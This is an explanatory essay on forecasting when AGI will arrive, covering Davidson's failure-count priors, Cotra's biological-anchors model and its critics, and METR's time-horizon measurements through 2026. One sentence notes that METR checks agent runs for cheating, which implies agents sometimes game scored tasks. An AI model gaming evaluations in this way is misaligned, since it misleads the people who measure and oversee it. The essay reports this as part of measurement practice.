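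The number of virtual successes, which are imaginary observations like Laplace's extra sunrise, determines how quickly failures lower a forecaster's estimate. Suppose the first trial has a 1/100 chance of success and a hundred trials fail. With ten virtual successes, the chance for the next trial falls only to 1/110, which suits someone who was already confident about how hard the task was. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/1,100, which suits someone who expected the task to be either very easy or nearly impossible. Davidson finds neither reaction sensible for AGI and prefers values between a half and one.

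The start date is when failures begin to count, and he mostly uses 1956. The last input is the definition of a trial, which might be a calendar year, a certain amount of research or a certain increase in computing power.

### The formula with one virtual success

Let *p* be the first-trial probability. Having one virtual success amounts to imagining 1/*p* earlier trials, exactly one of which succeeded. If *p* is 1/300, that means one success in 300. Each real failure adds a trial and no success, so after *n* failed years

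P(success next year) = 1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

Formally, the forecaster's beliefs about the true annual chance follow a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that can take many shapes, and this fraction is the distribution's mean.

To get the chance of success within *N* years, first work out the chance that all of them fail. Write *A* for 1/*p* + *n*. The first year fails with probability (*A* − 1)/*A*, the second with probability *A*/(*A* + 1), and so on up to (*A* + *N* − 2)/(*A* + *N* − 1). When these fractions are multiplied together, each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (*A* − 1)/(*A* + *N* − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives

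P(success within *N* years) = *N* / (1/*p* + *n* + *N* − 1)

Counting from 1956, *n* is 70 at the end of 2026. This value of *n* assumes that AGI has not arrived yet, though the San Diego authors think it has. From then until 2100, *N* is 74. The last column of the table shows what the same person would have estimated for a 74-year period before any failures.

| First-trial probability | Next year | By 2036 | By 2100 | Within 74 years, with no failures yet |
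|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% | 51% | 99% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 6% | 30% | 43% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 3% | 17% | 20% |
| 1/1000 | 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 7% |

These figures illustrate the formula and are not Davidson's own forecasts. The answer depends heavily on *p*. Seventy years of failure cut Laplace's 99% to 51%, but they barely change an estimate that starts with a *p* of 1/1000, because success within that time was already unlikely. With one virtual success, the median time to success before any failures is 1/*p* − 1 trials, which is 299 years for a *p* of 1/300.

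Davidson concludes from this that a long history of failed attempts is a poor reason to dismiss AGI in the near future, which many people find surprising. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must be relying mostly on a belief that, even before research began, AGI looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson bases *p* on reference classes, which are sets of past cases that resemble the one in question. According to *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, most competitive forecasters start this way. Cases that resemble AGI are hard to find.

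Davidson thinks the most relevant class is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Taken at face value, they suggest something like a 50% chance of success within 50 years, or a *p* of 1/50. Because the list contains only successes, he lowers the chance to 25% within a hundred years, which gives a *p* of 1/300.

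Technologies that change work and society as much as AGI might are much rarer. If history contains two such changes, he calculates that *p* should be below 1/130, since the arrival of AGI specifically must be less likely than that of at least one transformative technology. He also checks that the method wouldn't predict absurdly many breakthroughs. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and he expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive per decade on average, *p* for each should be below about 1/100. The best data are on well-known mathematical conjectures, of which about one in 170 is resolved each year, but he considers this class the least relevant.

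Davidson settles on a range for *p* from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. In the illustration above, tripling *p* to 1/100 raises the chance of arrival by 2100 from 17% to 30%, and dividing it by three lowers the chance to about 7%. So the choice of which past projects count as similar affects the estimate more than seventy years of observed failure do.

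In the discussion of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, a defender of Laplace's rule suggested to Davidson that a high *p* might not be absurd, since the Dartmouth participants were very optimistic. The defender added that people may call AGI "highly ambitious" only because it has resisted decades of work, in which case a low *p* counts the failures twice. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all labour. But he conceded that knowing about the failures might have made his range too low.

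He also gave a reason to distrust very high values of *p*. Suppose someone starts with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible and otherwise follows Laplace's rule. The rule makes 64 years of failure so surprising that their belief in impossibility rises above 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 2%. If they instead start with a *p* of 1/100, the chance by 2036 is higher, at 6.3%, because their belief in impossibility rises only to 29%.

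The estimate also depends on the start date, but much less so if early years are given less weight. One could start counting in 5000 BC, since people have always wanted machines to do their work. With a *p* of 1/100, Davidson gets an 8.9% chance by 2036 for a start in 1956, and only 0.22% for a start in 5000 BC. But the second figure treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When he weights each year by the pace of technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 trials and the chance rises to 5%. If the failures count only from 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, the chance is 12%.

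### Counting research and computation

Treating each calendar year as one trial ignores the fact that far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore tries counting each 1% increase in the total research effort so far as a trial. Based on the number of published papers, he assumes that this effort grows by about 11% a year for AI, while American research as a whole grew by 4.3% a year. AI therefore gets about ten trials a year, compared with about four for a field growing at the ordinary rate. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at the ordinary rate would get the same forecast as it did with calendar years. AI's faster growth then raises his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

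He also tries counting each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system to date as one trial. A tenfold increase is then about 231 trials, whether it takes ten years or one. To compare computation with research, he uses a seven-year period in which better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition result 44-fold, while total research effort roughly doubled. This suggests that one doubling of research is worth about five and a half doublings of computation. He assumes that computation will become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and that the most expensive training run will by then cost between $100 million and $100 billion. (In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million.) His central estimate is 15%, based partly on estimates of the brain's computing power.

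These versions use more information about the world than the calendar-year version, but they rest on more speculation and may count the same growth twice. Someone who chose a high *p* because they expected AI research to expand quickly shouldn't raise the forecast again when it does.

For his overall forecast, Davidson initially gives 30% weight to each of the three definitions and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions that had most expected AGI by 2020. The results are:

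| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

*Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a summary by the research group Epoch AI, puts the probability of AGI at about 6% by 2030 and 11% by 2050, with the median arrival date after 2100. The probabilities for early dates fall as years pass without AGI. Davidson calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%.

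### Whether "trials" make sense

Many readers object that inventing something isn't like rolling a die once a year. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on the electric light bulb for centuries with no chance of success, because they lacked the materials and any theory of electricity. By the late nineteenth century, success was close to inevitable. A model that assumes a constant yearly chance is wrong about both periods. Defenders can point to Thomas Edison, who tested one filament after another until something worked, but those trials took place over a short period, after other people had spent decades making the bulb feasible.

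Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic and tests how much it matters. In one variation, AGI requires several separate achievements, so success in the first few years is very unlikely. He keeps the chance of success within a hundred years the same as before, so the probability removed from the early years moves to later ones. For a *p* of 1/300, this raises the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements, and to 6.9% with a hundred. Models in which researchers must complete the steps in order give similar results.

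This defence works well for the person in isolation, who has no idea how many steps remain, but much less well for anyone who has some idea. Someone in 1850 who understood electricity could have known that the light bulb was closer than they would have estimated from a count of past failures. Similarly, someone who agrees with Deutsch that AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, or who believes larger versions of current systems will be enough, has information that the model leaves out.

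### One probability or many

One of the academics who reviewed Davidson's report was uneasy about expressing this much uncertainty as a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin with a completely unknown bias both get 50% for heads, though we know much more about the first. The reviewer wanted a set of weighted probability estimates and a decision rule that uses all of them.

Suppose that preparing for AGI uses 1 unit of resources and saves 6 if AGI arrives within ten years. Five forecasters seem equally credible. Four see no chance of such an early arrival, and the fifth sees a 50% chance. Their average is 10%, so preparing saves 0.6 units on average, less than the 1 it uses. A more cautious planner might instead try to limit the worst regret, meaning the average loss from making the wrong choice. If the fifth forecaster is right, failing to prepare loses 2 units on average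 (half of 6, minus the 1 not used). If the others are right, preparing wastes 1 unit. The cautious planner therefore prepares.

Davidson's model accounts for this better than the coin example suggests, because the number of virtual successes reflects how firmly the forecaster holds a probability. Two forecasters can both say 1/100 today but revise that estimate by very different amounts after another fifty years of failure. The published 8% leaves this information out, as does any policy based only on that figure. The low and high estimates, 1% and 18%, are a better guide to how much is unknown.

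### Events with no agreed probability

The 2026 essay *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* makes a more radical objection, that the risk of an AI catastrophe has no canonical probability, meaning a figure that all reasonable scientific frameworks would roughly agree on given the available evidence. The risk of a huge asteroid strike does have one, because astronomers agree about orbits and every new observation bears on the answer. With AI, people who expect disaster and people who expect institutions to keep it under control can both account for everything that has happened so far. The likelihood ratio between the two views is therefore close to 1, and each side keeps the odds it started with. Some news may even drive them further apart. If a new model finds many security flaws in software, one side may see a dangerous ability and the other a chance to repair the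 flaws.

A commenter replied that the inhabitants of a planet never hit by a meteor could still work out what a moon-sized one would do. The author agreed, because the inhabitants would understand how meteors behave, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. The commenter also thought that ordinary facts about algorithms, economics and politics provide plenty of evidence about AI, which seems the stronger point. Two detailed views of how AI works will rarely make exactly the same predictions for long, unless their supporters keep adjusting them to fit.

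The essay is about catastrophes, and part of it doesn't apply to arrival dates. It argues that nobody can confirm in any finite time that humanity has permanently lost its potential, but people with an agreed definition can check whether AGI exists in 2100. The argument about evidence does apply to a count of failed years, and there we can calculate its strength. Someone with a *p* of 1/100 would have given 70 years of failure a 59% chance, and someone with a *p* of 1/1000 would have given it 93%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6 in favour of the second person, and it would never exceed about 10 even if the failures went on forever. Their estimates for next year currently differ by a factor of six, and only thousands of years of failure would bring them close together.

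So waiting won't settle a disagreement about *p* soon enough to be useful, and the two people need other evidence. The essay's remedy is for them to agree in advance on an observable event that must come before the outcome, and on which direction it should shift each person's view. For arrival dates, the event might be an AI system carrying out a particular kind of research project without help.

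Davidson describes the forecast he gets from counting past failures as a starting point. Someone who arrives at 5% should then ask whether the evidence the model leaves out, including the abilities of current AI systems, should raise or lower that figure. In 2021 he thought this evidence would lower the forecast for the next few years, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By the end of 2026, with AI proving famous conjectures and doing a good deal of skilled work, leaving this evidence out more likely makes the forecast too low.

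## Estimating a date from the brain's computing power

A forecaster who only counts failed years can't tell how much work remains. Someone who knew how much computation advanced AI requires could estimate when enough will be available from how fast the supply is growing. Nobody knows the requirement, but several forecasters have used the brain as a guide because it already does the kind of work advanced AI would have to do.

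In 1988, Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. He started from the retina, then the best-understood part of the brain, and estimated that a whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He chose 2010 because he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by then. They reached it in 2008, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec had already moved his date to 2040 in 1999, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

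Moravec had estimated the computation a brain uses while it runs. Modern AI systems need vastly more than that for training, in which a computer adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, using a huge number of examples. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the cost of training in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She asked when a project could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model would probably have to be about as capable as a person, but Cotra defined it by its effects rather than by the range of work it can do.

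Cotra didn't use benchmark scores to judge how close AI was to this goal, but her forecast isn't based on reasoning alone. It also uses measurements of how much more computing power training takes as models get larger, and of how quickly algorithms improve.

### From a brain to a training run

Computer scientists measure computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that matching a brain takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each carries about one signal a second, and matching a signal takes perhaps one FLOP, which gives a total of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Scott Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, describes the rest of the calculation. Cotra assumed that AI would be ten times less efficient than a brain and so would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At about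 10 FLOP per parameter, the model would have 10¹⁵ parameters, compared with about 10¹¹ for GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.

Larger models need more training examples. Extrapolating from earlier systems, Cotra got roughly

training computation = *H* × 10³⁰ FLOP

Here *H* is the "horizon" in seconds, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Someone playing a slot machine sees the result in a second, while someone starting a company may have to wait ten years. An AI's horizon is short if it can learn to write books by learning to write good sentences, but much longer if nobody can judge its work until it has finished a whole book. A horizon of about nine hours implies 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

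Cotra didn't know which horizon was right, so she used three ranges, along with three other comparisons with biology. These are her six anchors. Epoch AI, in a summary on which Cotra gave feedback, lists these medians:

| Anchor | What training would resemble | Median FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with *H* up to 17 minutes | 10³² |
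| Genome | Training a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with *H* from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with *H* from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | The activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The evolution figure comes from multiplying about 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal. The last number is roughly right for a nematode worm, and worms are so numerous that other animals barely affect the total. The same kind of multiplication for a single childhood gives only 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times what it took to train GPT-3. Cotra thought this was far too low, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, so she raised it.

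She gave the three brain-sized networks a combined 65% of the weight, the evolution and genome anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were much too low.

### When there will be enough

The other half of the calculation is about supply. If researchers find an algorithm that achieves the same result with half the computation, everyone's computers become twice as useful. Forecasters therefore use effective compute, which Open Philanthropy defines, in a later report by Tom Davidson, as

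effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion by 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP.

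Together, the growth rates she assumed for the years after 2025 multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year. If growth is steady, then

years to wait = log(computation needed / computation available) / log(growth per year)

Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP. If a transformative model needs 10³⁵, near the middle of the table, the gap is twelve orders of magnitude, and growth of 2.5 times a year would close it in about thirty years, around 2050. Cotra's full calculation, which used a range of possibilities for each anchor, gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She chose 2050 as her median to avoid suggesting too much precision.

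The anchors differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, but the estimated date depends on the logarithm of the computing requirement, so a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than eight years. When Alexander changed the weights, the spending limit and several growth rates all at once, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

### "The Trick That Never Works"

In "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works", Yudkowsky argues against imagined opponents including Moravec and Open Philanthropy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he points out, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That prediction is obviously absurd because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. They also use computation in very different ways, and he thinks a prediction based on computation sounds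 more reasonable only because people know less about how brains and chips use it.

The analogy is a little unfair, because more computation has repeatedly led to better AI, whereas more electricity has never by itself made a computer's programs cleverer. The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar point in reply, noting that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour spent on AI by only a few. Computation is therefore worth tracking, but this doesn't establish that an AI will need the same amount of it as a brain uses.

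Yudkowsky also argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. Cotra accounts for growing knowledge by assuming that algorithms improve steadily, but Yudkowsky thinks AGI will come from methods that use computation in a quite different way. He tests her assumption by applying it to the past, where it seems to imply that someone with the methods of 2006 could have played professional-level Go by using 8 to 16 times as much computation as Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. He finds this incredible, because researchers in 2006 could barely train networks with many layers and had no standard way to turn a lot more computation into better results.

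Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra, answered with figures from chess. A team with modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning to less than a thousandth. By that measure, hardware mattered far more. But the old algorithms basically can't reach the 2015 standard of play, however good the hardware. The measured value of better algorithms therefore depends heavily on whether the target is an old result or a new one, and Cotra's figure was based on an old one.

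Alexander illustrated the worry about missing ideas more playfully, by imagining a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the moon. With ship lengths doubling every 18 years and some deliberate fudging, this reasoning also gives a date of 2052.

Yudkowsky raised an objection to his own position in his opponents' voice. If the brain tells us almost nothing about the date, it's hard to see how he could know that 2050 was too late. He conceded that there was "some justice" in this, and distinguished his claim that the method was uninformative from his own reasons for expecting AGI sooner. Knowledge rarely gets lost, so the most efficient known way to build an AI keeps needing less computation. In 1960, rerunning evolution might have been the only method anyone could have described. Training a network takes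 far less computation, and he expected later methods to bring the amount closer to what running a single brain requires.

### Bounding the date

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms but still found the report useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra described. He also thought computation probably wasn't the only obstacle, since some tasks might offer too few chances to practise. He didn't read Cotra's median as the most likely year because, unlike a climate scientist who tries to include every major influence on the temperature, she had left out influences that were sure to matter.

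He thought the calculation could show which forecasts would be hard to defend. By 2060, on Cotra's assumptions, developers could afford nearly any training run she thought they might need, and they would have had forty years to deal with other obstacles. By 2100 they could afford as much computation as evolution had used. His conclusions were:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
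|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

This use of the anchors is more modest, and Yudkowsky's complaint about unforeseen methods weakens it less. If someone finds a method that needs less computation, AI arrives before the bound, which is consistent with it. The bound fails only if the brute-force method wouldn't work even with enough computation. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't work. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to brain size, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky allowed for such failures by giving only a two-in-three chance that AI would arrive by 2100.

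His limit on early arrival was less secure, because the 50% ceiling for 2036 depends on effective compute not growing much faster than Cotra assumed. The late bounds still hold if it grows faster.

### The inputs, six years later

It did grow much faster. In February 2026, Alexander returned to the subject in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a 2025 analysis by John Crox of data from Epoch AI. He reported that effective compute had been growing about 10.7 times a year, while Cotra and Davidson had assumed 3.6. (That is more than the 2.5 implied by Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, perhaps because she expected spending to rise faster before then.)

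Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years if growth is 3.6 times a year and about 12 years if it is 10.7 times a year. Counting from 2020, the faster rate moves the date from 2042 to 2032.

Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computation, and so roughly foresaw the enormous investment in data centres. Their large mistake was to assume that better algorithms would make a given amount of computation about 1.3 times as useful each year, when the figure turned out to be about 3. Correcting that number alone cuts the 22 years to 13, or 30 years to about 16 if we start from growth of 2.5 times a year.

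Cotra had warned that she had "done very little research" on this input and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was the 44-fold improvement in image recognition that Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had measured, which Davidson also used. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on improving an image-recognition score but not on a kind of model that nobody had yet built. Matching AlexNet had become easy by the time of later research, which showed that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

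Her adjustment therefore went in the wrong direction, but it wasn't the main problem. With the 16-month figure unchanged, the wait in the example would have been 18 years, still much longer than 12.

Yudkowsky had suspected bias. He cited Platt's law, a joke that people always predict strong AI thirty years from the time of writing, and suggested that Cotra's adjustable inputs had made it easy to arrive at the usual answer. Nobody can rule this out, since she did use her judgement and it did favour a later date. But she knew of only one other systematic study of algorithmic progress, and Christiano's summary of it for her was that its results pointed to similar or slightly slower progress. An unbiased forecaster with the same evidence could easily have made the same mistake.

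### The successor model

In 2023, Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He added the work that AI systems would do on hardware and software research before AGI arrived. He guessed that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as an AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. AI would help developers cross that gap. Including that help brought the median date forward by about ten years, to the early 2040s. When Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into Davidson's model, the date became about 2030.

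Alexander presents this as the effect of correcting the growth rates, but Crox also cut the computation required for AGI from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. Faster growth by itself brought full automation of the economy forward only to late 2034. Crox lowered the requirement because he judged that AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He based that judgement on observing current AI systems, not on brains, so the date of 2030 is only partly a success for the biological method.

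### How much of the method survived

Alexander thinks the basic structure held up well, and the evidence mostly supports him. Much of the progress since 2020 has come from larger training runs, and effective compute has remained a useful way to measure it. No new method has made the calculation irrelevant, though Yudkowsky expected that one eventually would. The closest was the discovery around 2024 that models do better when they compute for longer before answering, which Alexander considers too small to count. AI systems have also gone far beyond GPT-4, but this doesn't clearly refute Yudkowsky's guess about the GPT design, because developers have changed how they train and run their models as well as making them larger.

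The biological part is harder to assess. Alexander notes that the forecast barely changes if you keep only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the strange anchors at either end roughly cancel out. Averaging many rough guesses may have worked as Cotra intended, or she may have been lucky, and he doesn't claim to know which.

Cotra named the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty, and critics focused largely on the anchors. The growth rate turned out to matter more, because an error in it affects every year until the requirement is met, while an error in the requirement shifts the date by a fixed number of years. One critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, complained that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. He mainly criticized the assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned the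 thin evidence on algorithms almost in passing.

The model also gave far too little weight to early dates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra should have used ranges instead of single values for important inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. In the simplified calculation, effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, so in twelve years it rises by less than seven orders of magnitude, from 10²³ to about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Of the six anchors, only the lifetime anchor has a median below that, and it had 5% of the weight. AGI by 2032 therefore looked very unlikely, even though Cotra had spread her estimate of the requirement over an enormous range. If she had allowed a one-in-four chance that growth would be around ten times a year, the early dates would have had several times as much probability.

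All of this tests the forecast's inputs, not the date it gives. Alexander calls a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer plausible, but he is comparing it with current opinion, which isn't unanimous. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel still has a median of 2050, for a demanding definition of AGI. Effective compute is growing three times faster than Cotra assumed, but that shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts that more of it will lead to advanced AI at all.

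Nobody has measured how much effective compute AGI needs, and estimates based on the brain are very rough. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* still measures progress in effective compute but estimates the requirement from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete.

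## What benchmark scores show, and the reasoning they need

A forecaster who uses test scores instead of the brain has something measured to work from, but a score describes only the tasks in the test. If an AI completes half of a set of programming tasks, all that follows is that it can complete half of those tasks. To get from there to advanced AI, someone has to add a bridging premise, an assumption that connects the score to the ability to do nearly all intellectual work. Written out, the argument looks like this:

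1. An AI system scores 90% on a certain benchmark.
2. Any system that scores 90% on it can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people.
3. So the system is advanced AI.

Running the benchmark again can't support the second line, the bridging premise, because that premise is about work the benchmark doesn't include. A similar premise about chess failed when Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do little else. Forecasters usually need only a weaker premise, such as the claim that advanced AI will follow within five years of a certain score, but a score alone can't establish that either.

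People's views of what intelligence is partly determine which bridging premise they find plausible. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes researchers who regard intelligence as a single capacity from those who regard it as many separate ones. If it is a single capacity, rising scores on many tests are evidence about untested tasks, whereas if it is many, each score is evidence mainly about its own kind of task. The two groups can therefore accept the same scores but disagree about whether advanced AI is close.

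### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks give a percentage, and it's hard to say what 70% on a programming test is worth to an employer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed expressing an AI's ability in human working time instead. An AI's time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes with a stated probability.

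METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on estimates. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve. If *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

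P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%. It is 80% when (*t*/*h*)ᵇ is 1/4. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, *b* was about 1. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

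A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, such as a freelancer who has never seen it, so METR thinks they probably overstate how long an expert who knew the project would take.

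An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less robust. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

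Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) found that among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have made early progress look faster than it was, but it can't explain the rapid growth since early 2025, because the best agents had already passed 30 minutes by then.

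### The November 2026 update

In March 2025, METR first estimated that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated that estimate in November 2026 using much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

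If the faster trend continued, AI horizons would grow from 40 hours to 2,000 hours, a working year, in fewer than six doublings, or by about the middle of 2028. That calculation also assumes that the 40-hour figure is right, though most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. It does not cover work unlike the tasks in the suite.

METR tried to measure some of that other work, and the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks, both of which depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have made some progress at designing tests. METR rated those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and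 newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". But METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

These results count against the simplest bridging premise, that a model with a week-long horizon in software can do a week of any intellectual work. They don't show how long the weakness will last.

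### When a benchmark runs out of hard tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. METR's older suite was close to this in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom. That gap is over three and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, discusses the result in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

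The interval is so wide because few tasks were long enough to be informative. On the curve above, with *b* equal to 1, a model with a 24-hour horizon succeeds at 75% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a 48-hour horizon at 86%. If a suite has twenty such tasks, doubling the horizon adds about two successes, a difference that luck or a couple of faulty tasks could easily produce. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

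Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, but she thought the result was informative. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. So saturation made it hard to say how good the model was, but it was clearly much better than earlier ones.

Cotra also doubted whether the measure would keep making sense. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test, but they can split a month-long project fairly well, and they should nearly always split one that takes years. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, AI agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to handle software projects of any size by dividing them up. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing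 a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

### Tasks that a computer can mark

Adding longer tasks can fix saturation, but not the way people choose tasks. Tasks in METR's main suite need clear instructions and a result that a computer can score, which excludes most jobs. Developers need the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries many answers and a program rewards the good ones. The easiest tasks to put in a benchmark are therefore often the ones that models have practised most.

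Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check. Consistent with this warning, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

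A score can also hide the difference between what a model does at its best and what it does reliably. On METR's 19 longest software tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 74% when one success was enough to count a task as solved, but 21% when it had to succeed reliably.

Such a gap matters more for some jobs than others. A mathematician who can check proofs by computer needs only one success in fifty attempts. A model that answers customers' questions about their medicines has to be right nearly every time, so the bridging premise for that job requires a measurement of the model's reliability.

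### Naam's comparison with real work

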